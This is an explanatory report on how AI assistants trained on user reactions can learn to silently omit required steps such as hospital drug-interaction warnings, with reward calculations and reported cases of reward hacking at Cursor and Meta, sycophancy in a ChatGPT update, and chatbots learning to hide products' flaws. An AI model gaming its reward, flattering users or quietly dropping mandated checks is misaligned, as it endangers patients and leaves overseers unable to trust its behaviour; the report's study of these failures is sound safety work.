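# Detecting and judging required steps that an adaptive AI assistant has learned to omit

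## Required steps and systems that learn from their users

An adaptive AI assistant keeps changing after its release in response to how people react to it. Many assistants work under rules that require them to give a warning, run a check or notify someone in certain situations. Users often dislike these steps because they interrupt. A system that learns from its users can therefore learn to omit a required step, and people may not notice because the rest of the work carries on as before. The problem belongs partly to machine learning and partly to patient safety, where doctors' dismissal of computer warnings has been a problem for years.

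In a hypothetical hospital, an AI assistant helps doctors and other prescribers enter drug orders. The hospital keeps a list of risky drugs. For every new order of a drug on the list, the assistant must show a warning about interactions with the patient's other medicines and ask the prescriber to confirm. Prescribers place 1,000 such orders a week. They heed 6% of the warnings by changing or cancelling the order, and dismiss the rest. One warning in 500 prevents serious harm to a patient. So when the assistant follows the rule every time, prescribers act on 60 warnings a week and two patients avoid serious harm.

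The numbers are made up but plausible. Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020), in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, report that clinicians at a large New York hospital system ordered the shingles vaccine after 6.43% of the alerts that recommended it. Weingart, Simchowitz and Padolsky (2009) studied drug alerts in Massachusetts outpatient practices, where an expert panel estimated that it took 331 alerts to prevent one adverse drug event (an injury from a medicine). Only 49 of the 402 events that the alerts probably prevented were potentially serious, or one for about every 2,700 alerts. The invented warnings do better than that, which is reasonable to expect because they cover only risky drugs.

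In this example, the warning and the request to confirm together make up a *required step*, which is a communication or check that a law, a protocol (a written procedure) or a rule of the deployer requires whenever a stated condition holds. The deployer is the organisation that uses the assistant, here the hospital. The condition is called the *trigger*, here a new order for a listed drug. An assistant that showed every warning but stopped waiting for the confirmation would still omit the step, because the rule requires both.

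The *performance rate* is the number of times the assistant carried out the step divided by the number of triggers. A week with 1,000 triggers and 870 completed steps has a performance rate of 87%. A holiday week with 500 triggers and 435 completed steps has the same rate, so a drop in the number of warnings doesn't by itself show that the assistant is omitting more of them. A *learned omission* is a fall in the performance rate caused by the system adapting to user reactions. If a software fault blocked the warning screen, the rate would also fall, but that would not be a learned omission. A learned omission need not be harmful, and some may turn out to be improvements.

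### Alerts and overrides

Hospital software produced warnings of this kind long before language models. A clinical alert is a message that the electronic health record (the software that holds patients' notes, orders and results) shows a clinician when a patient's data meet a rule's conditions. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* notes that such rule-based alerts are required in every certified record system in the United States. Some alerts are interruptive, meaning the clinician has to respond before going on, while others appear at the side of the screen. The shingles alert that Chen and colleagues studied appeared in a tab on the right of the screen, where a clinician could open a set of orders to sign, override the alert, postpone it, record that the patient had declined, or ignore it.

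An *override* is a clinician's decision to dismiss an alert or to act against its recommendation. Overrides are poor evidence that clinicians have judged an alert on its merits. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient-safety site, explains that the vast majority of alerts are clinically inconsequential, so clinicians are usually right to ignore them, but that they then ignore the critical ones as well. The eCQI Resource Center's *Clinical decision support (CDS) alert fatigue*, an entry in a government glossary, defines the condition as overriding or ignoring further alerts without attending to them, after receiving too many. One prescriber in the invented hospital may dismiss a warning because the patient has taken both drugs safely for years, and another may dismiss it unread, but the software records the same click for both.

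That click becomes a *user feedback signal* once somebody turns it into training data. Ratings, acceptances, edits and complaints can become signals in the same way.

### Omissions, refusals and wrong actions

Suppose a prescriber orders a listed drug for a patient who already takes an antibiotic that interacts with it. If the assistant accepts the order without showing a warning, it has omitted the required step. If it declines to process the order, it has refused, and the prescriber knows this at once. If it shows a warning that names the wrong antibiotic, it has taken a wrong action. If it cancels the order without asking, and the hospital's rules prohibit that, it has taken a forbidden action. An inspector reviewing the week's records can find the incorrect warning or the cancelled order, but an order accepted without the required warning looks like any other.

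Medical researchers make a coarser distinction, between errors of commission and errors of omission. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on 1,100 tasks drawn from real consultations between primary-care doctors and specialists. Physicians rated each possible action in advance for how far its benefit outweighed its harm. Recommending an inappropriate action counted as commission, and leaving out an appropriate one counted as omission. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors, so a safety test that looked only for harmful recommendations would have missed most of them. These omissions were gaps in medical advice, not breaches of a rule, and the study did not test whether the models had learned them from users.

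*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) scored the two kinds of harm separately across 60 clinical scenarios and counted refusals as omissions, giving the worst omission score to a response that wholly refuses to engage. That makes sense from the patient's side, since the patient goes without the information either way. For a deployer, however, an open refusal is quite different from an unannounced omission. In one scenario, a patient with ten days of a sedative left asks how to taper off it, and Claude Opus, a model from Anthropic, openly declined to give a schedule in all five graded responses. A real patient who read that answer would know what was missing and could look elsewhere.

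The same benchmark shows that the number of omissions found depends heavily on how an omission is defined. A structured evaluation found harmful omissions in 551 responses, but the study's main automated judge, using a different rubric, gave 477 of those responses an omission score of zero. Two physicians who applied the judge's rubric agreed with the judge about as well as they agreed with each other, or better. Gringras concludes that the rubric is at fault and that a better judge using it would have the same problem. A required step is easier to grade in this respect than the quality of medical advice, because the rule already states what should have happened and when.

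### Policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a number called the *reward* rates the result, and training adjusts the system to make highly rated actions more likely. The *policy* is the learned rule the system uses to choose its next action. Lecture slides from Vanderbilt University (2019) describe it as a mapping, possibly probabilistic, from the situations a learner perceives to the actions it takes.

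For the hospital's assistant, the situation *s* includes the new order, the patient's other medicines and perhaps the identity of the prescriber. The policy carries out the warning step in situation *s* with probability π(warn | *s*), and the hospital's rule requires this probability to be 1 in every situation that contains a trigger. The expected performance rate is the average of that probability over all triggers. A learned omission can lower the probability slightly in all of these situations, or lower it to zero for one drug or one impatient prescriber and leave it at 1 in the rest.

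OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after a faulty update to ChatGPT, describes the training procedure for language models. The model writes responses to a prompt, the trainers rate them using several reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The ratings can reflect correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight given to each shapes the model's behaviour. Nothing in this procedure preserves a required step unless the combined signals reward it. A signal built from prescribers' reactions would mostly count against the step, since they dismiss 94% of warnings.

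People cannot rate every response, so developers often train a second model to rate responses in their place. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes this *reward model* as a model of human preferences that acts as the reward function. It extends people's judgements to cases they never saw. If the hospital's vendor trained a reward model on dismissals, the model could give a low score to a warning about a drug that no prescriber had yet ordered.

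### Where the change takes place

User reactions can alter an assistant at several points, and what an investigator can later find out depends a good deal on which.

The most thorough change is to the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how a neural network responds. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor does this with its coding model, Composer. Cursor collects users' responses to the current version, turns them into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. At that pace, the invented hospital would go through about 33 versions of its assistant in a week. Each version would meet about 30 triggers, too few to reveal a modest fall in the performance rate.

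A developer who saves each version of a model's weights, or checkpoint, knows when the model changed and can run the old version beside the new one. But the difference between two checkpoints is a very long list of small numerical changes, which doesn't show that the model now gives, for example, fewer interaction warnings. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning in deployed systems, argues for less human involvement in such updates, because relying on people to decide when and how the policy changes means missing out on performance gains indefinitely. That argument is reasonable for whatever the reward measures, but it gives no reassurance that the model will keep a required step that the reward leaves out.

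A hospital can also leave the assistant and its alert rules unchanged and put a separate filter between them and the clinician. Withholding an alert that the underlying rule would have shown is called *alert suppression*. Chen and colleagues built such a filter for the shingles alert and describe it as the first machine-learning model for suppressing alerts to go into practice. For each of the next day's appointments, it predicts whether the clinician will respond to the alert, mainly from that clinician's history of responding. The filter hides alerts that score below a threshold, which is set to remove about half of them. The model retrains every day on the previous day's data and resets the threshold. The same method could suppress mandatory drug warnings, which are more serious than vaccination reminders.

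This route can leave a better record than any of the others. The New York system stores each prediction with its score, its date and the threshold in force, so an investigator can list the alerts that the filter held back. It is harder to tell why the model gave a particular visit a low score, but the model has few enough inputs that the investigator can guess.

An assistant can also learn from its users through *memory*. Tan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience*, say that a common approach is to adapt an assistant's stored memories or skills while its weights stay fixed. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested what happens to such memories in two assistant frameworks with sixteen models. In one simulated case, a user insists that throwing belongings away is never correct and asks for a method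 of keeping everything. The assistant writes this preference into a profile. When the user asks in a new chat for a decluttering guide for a client, the assistant tells the client to catalogue every item. Similarly, a prescriber might say "I know about this interaction" while treating one patient, and the assistant could save a standing note that this doctor needs no interaction warnings.

The notes are ordinary files that anyone with access can read, but they may be wrong about where their contents came from. Mao and colleagues found that in 38.8% of runs, the saved note stated the user's claim with more authority than the user had given it. An omission that affects only one user is also easy to miss in overall figures. If a doctor who places 20 of the week's 1,000 orders stops getting warnings altogether, the hospital-wide rate at which the step is performed is still 98%.

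An assistant can learn from the same user reactions by changing either its weights or its written instructions. In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) built a desktop assistant, Coco, that offers help unprompted and learns from whether the user accepts or rejects it. One version of Coco trains a small set of add-on weights on these reactions. Another rewrites a list of bullet-point instructions in its own prompt, the text that the model reads before it acts. Because learning from these reactions alone could lead Coco to intervene less and so receive fewer signals, the team added a search for missed opportunities. If the second version had still learned to keep quiet, someone could have read the list and perhaps found the instruction responsible.

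Finally, *staff* may make the change themselves. After prescribers complain, for example, an engineer might add a sentence to the assistant's prompt about avoiding needless interruptions, or a pharmacist might take a drug off the list. The learning then happens in the organisation rather than the software, but the warning still disappears. Hospitals have long removed alert rules by hand, often for good reason. Staff edits can also take effect quickly. When OpenAI saw how its update was behaving in April 2025, it changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night, before it began to withdraw the model. Whether an edit leaves a record depends on whether the organisation keeps old versions and writes down its reasons. OpenAI admitted that it had explained too little about the changes in its release notes for the faulty update.

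### What a deployer has to find out

The hospital can tell whether the step is missing only if it knows how many orders called for a warning and how many warnings appeared. It should not have to rely on the assistant for both figures.

If an assistant goes from performing a required step 100% of the time to 60%, the cause might be a filter trained on dismissals, a note in memory, or a prompt that someone edited after a complaint. It might equally be a broken link to the pharmacy database, which retraining the assistant would not fix.

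A performance rate of 60% means that the assistant omits 400 warnings a week, but the rate doesn't measure how much harm those omissions do. If the omitted warnings are as useful as the rest, the hospital fails to prevent 0.8 serious harms a week, or about 40 a year. If the assistant omitted only warnings that would never have helped anyone, the omissions would do no harm and prescribers would have 400 fewer interruptions a week, although the hospital would still be breaking its own rule.

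## Why training on user reactions favours silence

An assistant can learn to omit warnings even if nobody at the hospital wants fewer of them. The log records when a prescriber dismisses a warning, but it records no reaction when the assistant doesn't show one. If training treats a dismissal as a loss and a missing reaction as zero, silence scores better than a warning that prescribers dismiss often enough. The dismissal rate at which this happens depends on the reward values, and Cursor has published an example.

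### The reward for a code suggestion

Cursor's editor includes a model called Tab, separate from Composer, that predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) how the company trains this model on the suggestions that users accept and reject. They wanted it to make no suggestion when it was unlikely to be right, because wrong suggestions distract people.

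To illustrate the method, they give an accepted suggestion a reward of 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing 0. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This expected reward is positive only when *p* is above 25%. Below that, a policy that maximises reward shows nothing. More generally, if acceptance adds *a* to the reward and rejection subtracts *c*, showing something increases expected reward when *p* exceeds *c*/(*a* + *c*). Without a penalty for rejection, the threshold would be zero and the policy would have no reason to stay silent.

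The reward that Cursor uses in production also accounts for a suggestion's size and for the possibility of jumping to another place in the code and suggesting more there. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If both are relative changes over the same amount of work, programmers accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) while seeing fewer. That is a good outcome for code completion, where no rule requires a suggestion.

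A model can improve while making more suggestions. GitHub reports that its April 2025 update to a similar model in Copilot, its coding assistant, showed 17.9% more suggestions and had a 10% higher acceptance rate. Developers then complained that it suggested too much. GitHub's engineers responded partly by adding training examples in which the right edit was no edit, and the May update showed 18.8% fewer suggestions.

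### The same reward for a drug warning

Prescribers in the invented hospital heed 6% of warnings, so showing one adds 0.06 − 0.25 = −0.19 units to the assistant's score on average. Over a week, the 60 heeded warnings add 45 units and the 940 dismissed ones subtract 235, for a total of −190. An assistant that showed no warnings would score 0.

Acceptance of real alerts varies widely, and much of the range lies below the threshold. *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care* found that clinicians accepted between 2.2% and 43.1% of high-severity interaction alerts, depending on the drug classes involved. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* studied 112 clinicians and found that the median clinician accepted 0.0% of drug alerts and 19.4% of best-practice alerts, which are a broader group of clinical prompts. Under Cursor's illustrative reward, these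 rates give the following results.

| Alert | Share accepted | Expected reward for showing it |
|---|---|---|
| Drug alerts, median clinician | 0.0% | −0.25 |
| Interaction alerts, least accepted drug classes | 2.2% | −0.228 |
| Warnings in the invented hospital | 6% | −0.19 |
| Best-practice alerts, median clinician | 19.4% | −0.056 |
| Interaction alerts, most accepted drug classes | 43.1% | +0.181 |

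A policy that could distinguish the drug classes would keep showing the alerts in the bottom row and drop the rest. It might drop alerts for repeat prescriptions first, because the odds that a clinician accepted an interaction alert were 97% lower when the patient had received the drug before.

A drug warning can be useful even when it is dismissed, whereas a programmer who rejects a code suggestion has usually gained little from it. A prescriber might read the warning, decide that the patient needs both drugs and order an extra blood test. The prescriber has then used the warning as the hospital intended, but the log shows a dismissal. The warnings are therefore more valuable than the 6% suggests, and the reward does not reflect the difference.

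Suppose the hospital tries to correct this by adding a reward *H* whenever a warning prevents serious harm. One warning in 500 does so, which brings the expected reward for showing a warning to −0.19 + *H*/500. This is positive only if *H* is greater than 95, or about the total reward for 127 accepted warnings. That is a reasonable reward for preventing a serious injury, but the hospital must also record the prevented harm. If it records one case in ten, *H* has to exceed 950, and if it records none, no value of *H* makes a difference.

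Warnings also vary widely around the average in how much harm they prevent. Weingart and colleagues estimated that 10% of the alerts they studied accounted for 60% of the injuries prevented. With the same concentration, the invented hospital's 100 most valuable warnings each week would prevent harm once in 83 times, and would be worth showing once *H* exceeded 16. The other 900 would prevent harm once in 1,125 times, and would be worth showing only once *H* exceeded about 214. A reward that included harm could teach an assistant to keep the valuable warnings and drop many of the others. A reward based on acceptance alone would do this only if prescribers happened to heed the valuable ones more.

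### Why the benefit rarely reaches the training data

The log records a prescriber's annoyance within seconds, but an injury from a drug interaction may take days or weeks to appear, a delay that matters a great deal when a system learns quickly. Jackson and colleagues explain that their training method needs data from the version of the model they are improving, so they release a new version and collect reactions to it every 1.5 to 2 hours. If the hospital updated its model every two hours, at most two of its 84 weekly updates could include a prevented harm, even if the hospital learned of it at once. If the news took two weeks to arrive, it would concern a version the hospital had replaced 168 updates earlier.

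A prevented injury also produces no event that anyone can log, so Weingart's team had to rely on a panel's estimates. Researchers evaluating medication alerts often measure something easier, such as prescribing errors or clinicians' responses. The systematic review *How intervention studies measure the effectiveness of medication safety-related clinical decision support* lists only five studies that used patient harm as their primary outcome.

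In the survey *Preventing dispensing errors by alerting for drug confusions*, 52% of pharmacy staff opposed removing an alert about easily confused drugs after a year without incidents, because the alert might be the reason there had been none. A training process that uses only click data cannot account for this possibility.

The benefit of a warning also goes to someone other than the user whose reaction trains the assistant. Each warning takes a few seconds of the prescriber's time but protects the patient from injury. If the patient falls ill and goes to a different hospital, the prescriber may never hear of it.

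Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, isolated the effect of delay in a simpler setting, where the person giving feedback also bears the consequences. They trained chatbots to advise simulated customers, played by another language model, on choosing between products. When the customers rated the advice immediately, their satisfaction rose during training, but the real value of their purchases fell below zero. The chatbots had learned to exaggerate a product's good points and to omit or play down its bad ones. When customers saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating the advice, satisfaction and real value rose together. An online study with human participants also favoured the chatbots trained on delayed ratings.

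Delayed ratings would help the hospital less, since the prescriber does not experience the outcome. Someone would have to tell the prescriber what happened to each patient, or simulate it, before asking for a rating. Even people who are directly affected can prefer the worse response at the time. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that participants were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals.

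### Policies, reward models and filters

The calculation above applies most directly to a system like Tab, in which user reactions change the policy. The training method compares actions that the model tries at random, so an assistant that always warned would give it nothing to compare. But language models usually choose their output with some randomness, so the assistant would occasionally omit a warning by accident. The omission would earn 0, while a warning would earn −0.19 on average, so training would make omissions more common. No part of such a system has to calculate the chance that a prescriber will heed a warning. Jackson and colleagues presume that Tab represents something like this chance internally, but they leave that to the training process.

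When a reward model is trained on ratings, the bias enters one step earlier, as that model learns what people dislike. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) built a reward model from about 186,000 reactions in real conversations with chatbots. In a preliminary sample, 17% of users' follow-up messages were negative about the previous answer and only 1% were positive. Some users complained about correct refusals, so *WildReward* used another language model to find and fix about 572 such labels, or 0.3% of the data.

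On test cases where refusing was right, the smaller of the two reward models scored the refusal higher 90.4% of the time with that small correction and 28.5% of the time without it. On harmless requests, the uncorrected version did better, scoring the helpful answer higher 97.0% of the time, compared with 72.0% for the corrected version. A developer who tested only harmless requests would therefore have chosen the version biased against refusals. Refusals differ from warnings, but users can complain unjustifiably about a correct warning in the same way.

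A developer can test a reward model before using it to train an assistant. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested an openly available reward model, which gave plain statements such as "The answer is (A)" an average score of 4.03 and expressions of uncertainty such as "I think it's" a score of −1.86. The hospital's vendor could similarly score the same response with and without the interaction warning. If the warning consistently lowered the score, the vendor would discover the problem before any prescriber missed a warning.

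A filter uses a cut-off instead of a reward. Thakkar (2022), in *copilot internals*, took apart the code of GitHub Copilot and found a small statistical model that calculates a score from 11 features, including whether the user accepted the previous suggestion. If the score is below 15%, Copilot doesn't request a suggestion. GitHub had not said what the score predicts, but Cursor's engineers guess it predicts the chance of acceptance. A filter with that cut-off would withhold the invented hospital's warnings, at 6%, but let through best-practice alerts, at 19.4%. Thakkar saw no sign that the filter applied when users opened Copilot's separate panel to ask for suggestions. That exception would not help a prescriber who doesn't know there is an interaction to ask about.

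A filter can look very accurate while withholding nearly everything. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter designed using data from 535 programmers at Microsoft. Applied to past sessions, it could have hidden 52.9% of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. That is a useful result for optional code suggestions. In the hospital, however, prescribers dismiss 94% of warnings, so a filter that hid them all would score higher on the same measure.

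Such a filter also depends heavily on who is using the system and what they are doing. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 66,329 interactions at a large technology company and found that a developer's past acceptance ratio was among the strongest predictors. In a smaller dataset, Mozannar and colleagues predicted acceptance with 61.9% accuracy from the usual records, and 83.6% once they added programmers' own accounts of what they had been doing or thinking. A filter trained on dismissals would therefore tend to withhold the most warnings from prescribers who dismiss them unread, and these prescribers may be the most likely to miss a drug interaction.

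The labels can count some rejected suggestions as wanted. In *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion*, de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi (2024) trained a filter on labels that counted a suggestion as wanted if the programmer had asked for it, even if the programmer then rejected it. A hospital could likewise count every warning that its rule requires as wanted, but the filter would then have nothing to learn about those warnings, and there would be little reason to apply it to them.

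### Acceptance and the quality of what remains

Training on acceptance can also make the output that remains worse. Mozannar and colleagues tested this by using predicted acceptance to choose which suggestion to show. For 164 programming problems with known solutions, a predictor scored every possible opening portion of the solution, from the first token (a word or fragment of a word) to the whole thing. The best choice was always the complete solution. But when the programmer had already written one or more lines, the highest-scoring portion ended within the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40, it was a single token, which gives a user less to object to than a longer suggestion would.

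The researchers acknowledge that the test has limits. They trained the predictor only on suggestions that Copilot had shown, which may already have been short, and the bias did not appear when the programmer had written only a description of the task. But GitHub's *The road to better completions* later reported a similar concern. It says that the company originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then realised that this could favour many simple, short suggestions. GitHub now also measures how much accepted code programmers keep.

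Training on user reactions could distort drug warnings in either direction. If the reward is based on how often prescribers change their orders, an assistant might learn to make warnings more alarming than the evidence justifies. If it is based on ratings from busy prescribers, the assistant might learn to make warnings short and vague. In both cases, a performance rate that counts only whether the warning appeared would stay at 100%.

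### When the argument fails

The case for silence assumes that the assistant isn't penalised for omitting the step. Suppose training instead subtracts a penalty *m* whenever a trigger occurs and the assistant omits the step. Silence then earns −*m*, so showing the warning earns more when *p* − 0.25 is greater than −*m*, that is, when *p* is above 0.25 − *m*. A penalty of 0.10 lowers the threshold from 25% to 15%, which is still too high for the hospital's warnings. A penalty above 0.19 is enough for a warning with the average 6% chance of acceptance. But the rule covers every trigger, including orders from prescribers who never accept a warning, so the penalty has to exceed 0.25 to make showing the warning the better choice in every case.

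Penalising omissions is much more practical than rewarding prevented harm. The hospital only has to know which of the 1,000 triggers had no warning, not which two patients a week the warnings saved. But it does have to detect the omissions, and if it checks a random 5% of orders, the penalty for each omission it finds must exceed 5 to have the same effect. If the assistant reports whether a trigger occurred, it could avoid the penalty by failing to report one.

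Stating a penalty in the prompt is also different from applying it to the reward in training. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 leading models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer and allowed them to abstain, but they almost never did, however large the penalty. The test used exam questions rather than required steps, but it suggests that a prompt stating a penalty for omitting a warning may not offset what the model learned from users' dismissals.

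Other rewards used in training can also weaken the effect of a penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta chatbot trained partly on a prediction of whether users would respond with a heart emoji. This reward sometimes penalised justified refusals, and filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to counteract it. They kept the weight on safety at 0.3 and tried weights of 0.1 and 0.3 on the predicted hearts. In a live test, these two versions received 9.7% and 28% more hearts, respectively, than a version trained without the heart prediction. Both scored worse on safety, so the safety reward didn't prevent the damage, though it may have limited it.

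Silence also loses its advantage if users value the step enough to act on it. Some interaction alerts are accepted 43.1% of the time, and at that rate showing the alert earns more reward than hiding it, even without a penalty. In the pharmacy survey, 91% of respondents said they wanted alerts about confusing drug names or strengths. Whether this preference protects the alerts depends on the training signal, because people can approve of a warning in general and still dismiss it nearly every time. A better explanation might narrow that gap. In the 2026 experiment on refusals, adding one raised average satisfaction with infrequent refusals from 1.23 to 1.91.

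Finally, the reward has no effect on a step that the learned part of the system does not control. If ordinary software in the ordering system displays the warning and waits for confirmation, an assistant trained on dismissals cannot remove it. But the assistant may still influence whether the warning is triggered. For example, an assistant that fills in order forms could learn that prescribers complain less when it enters a new order as a renewal, and the software would then not display the warning.

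## Evidence from language-model assistants trained on user reactions

Several companies that train assistants on user reactions have reported that the training changed behaviour in unintended ways. Cursor's coding model began to ask more questions and write less code, while a Meta chatbot asked fewer questions and said goodbye more often. These cases are evidence that user reactions can add or remove a recurring behaviour in a live product, but not that they have removed a required step, because no rule required any of these behaviours.

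A brief search of news from 2026 found no deployment in which user feedback had made a mandatory notice or check less frequent. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a company would notice the decline only if it counted the step, and would then have to choose to publish it. Medical disclaimers have become rarer in chatbots' answers, but the cause is unclear.

### How Composer avoided bad rewards

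Jackson and colleagues describe how Cursor retrains Composer and report two cases of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in a way its designers did not intend.

One case involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data. Composer learned to write broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1 and the model has a 20% chance of success. Attempting the task then scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call scores 0. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call also scores −1, attempting the task becomes the better choice.

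The hypothetical hospital's vendor could make the same mistake by discarding every case in which the warning screen failed to load. The assistant could then learn to request the screen in a form that never loads. A log of requested warnings would still look normal, so the performance rate has to count the warnings that reached a prescriber.

In the other case, Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit looked risky, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function, the incentive to ask never reversed, and editing fell steeply. Cursor noticed because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code, and it changed the reward function until the rate stabilised. Jackson and colleagues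 don't give the new formula.

Cursor had an obvious reason to count edits, because they are a coding assistant's main product. Interaction warnings are a small part of what the hospital's assistant does, and the number of orders processed per hour might even rise as the warnings disappeared.

Composer's questions also complicate the argument that training on user reactions favours silence. The reward for Cursor Tab penalised rejected suggestions but not silence. Composer was penalised for bad edits but not for asking questions, so it interrupted its users more. A hospital assistant that lost reward whenever a prescriber later reversed an order might likewise learn to give more warnings than the rule requires. To predict whether an assistant will learn to omit a required step or overuse it, a deployer has to know how the reward treats both the step and its alternatives.

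Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live use makes reward hacking riskier but also harder to get away with. Hacking a simulated benchmark just earns a higher score, but real users complain, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it leads by definition to a better model. In an A/B test, which compares versions on separate groups of users, training Composer 1.5 this way increased the edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

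The argument is convincing for bad code, which programmers notice and dislike, but much weaker for required steps. Organisations often require a step because users would skip it if they could, and a prescriber who finds warnings annoying is unlikely to report that the warnings have stopped.

### Fewer questions and more goodbyes at Meta

The clearest numbers come from the Meta chatbot that Han and colleagues trained partly on predicted heart reactions. Users left a heart on about 0.1% of messages, often as they ended a conversation. In the data used to train the predictor, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. Han and colleagues compared three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight they gave to predicted hearts.

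| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts from users | Responses containing "bye" | Helpfulness score | Closing questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% | about half |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% | about half |

The team assigned users to the versions at random, with at least a million prompts for each version. Because the training was otherwise identical, the weight on hearts very probably changed the behaviour. The causal evidence is stronger here than for Composer, where Cursor diagnosed the problem in a system it kept changing.

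With a weight of 0.3, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye in message after message, especially when the user's messages made no sense. Han and colleagues recognised this as reward hacking. Both this version and the one with a weight of 0.1 also asked about half as many closing questions, such as "How can I help you further?", as the baseline. This loss was less conspicuous, and they list the 0.1 version as having no visible reward hacking.

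The goodbyes probably explain little of the increase in hearts. A 28% rise from 0.1% is 280 extra hearts per million messages. About 20,800 more messages per million contained "bye". If each was twice as likely as average to receive a heart, they would account for about 21 of the 280. Most of the rest presumably came from other changes, such as the more cheerful tone the team noticed. A developer who only banned the word "bye" would leave most of the training's effects in place.

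The drop in closing questions is the closest of these deployment cases to a learned omission, because user reactions halved how often a recurring behaviour appeared. It still falls well short of one because no rule required the questions, many of them were probably filler, and a performance rate can't be calculated without a trigger.

In one of the sample conversations, however, the reward favoured a step that a rule might well require: referring the user to support. The user says that the day is going badly, and the baseline chatbot ends its reply by asking what is on the user's mind. The reply with the higher predicted chance of a heart drops that question but offers a list of support resources. A single example can't establish a tendency, but it suggests that users don't dislike every kind of safety message.

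*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports a related bias in another Meta product, the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often left an early clarifying question unrated and then gave a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that followed. Models trained to predict thumbs-ups therefore scored wordy answers above clarifying questions.

Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 2% of immediate answers and 4% of answers that follow a clarifying question, but never to the question itself. Asking first leads to better-rated answers, but a model that scores one message at a time will rate the question at 0% and the immediate answer at 2%. A hospital assistant that must ask about kidney disease before recommending a dose could therefore learn to skip the question, even if prescribers preferred the doses it recommended after asking.

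Nie and colleagues observed this bias in the predictors but do not report that the released characters asked fewer questions. They found other problems with the same signals. People tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and farewells are common, which fits what Han and colleagues saw with hearts. The ratio of positive to negative ratings also differed between types of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a predictor could score well by recognising the type of conversation, regardless of the reply's quality.

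Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch increased engagement, but version 12 left the number of people engaging almost unchanged (+0.05%) and reduced how much they engaged by 2.9%. Reward model scores had already shown warning signs. A model trained on conversations with the public rated version 12's responses above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. Another, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting, meaning that training had pushed the responses into a range where the reward model's scores were no longer reliable. They now try to keep the share of comparisons in which the reward model rates a new version higher below 65%.

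Nie and colleagues don't connect the failure to clarifying questions, so version 12 is not a case of omission. But because of the failure and the biases in the predictors, they decided not to use thumbs-ups and similar signals as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. The signals now only help to rank candidate responses, and the team selects the best ones as training examples. This limits the influence of user reactions but doesn't remove it, since a clarifying question with a low score could still be left out of the training data. The measures they list for checking each version include emojis, false refusals and preachy tone, but not clarifying questions.

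### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. The model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

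A small change in weights can be enough to make training encourage flattery. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a candid one on the primary signal and 0.5 higher on user ratings. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, flattery changes the total by −0.18 + 0.05 = −0.13, so training discourages it. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the change is −0.14 + 0.15 = +0.01, so training encourages it. Flattery still scores 0.2 lower on the primary signal, but user ratings now outweigh that difference. A safety reward that keeps a hospital's warnings in place could lose its effect in the same way when the vendor adds a signal for prescriber satisfaction.

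OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment rather than an experimental result. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, so the ratings may have contributed a lot or only a little. The behaviour also only loosely resembles a learned omission. A reply that encourages an impulsive plan probably leaves out a caution that a better reply would include, but OpenAI's account includes no count of missing cautions.

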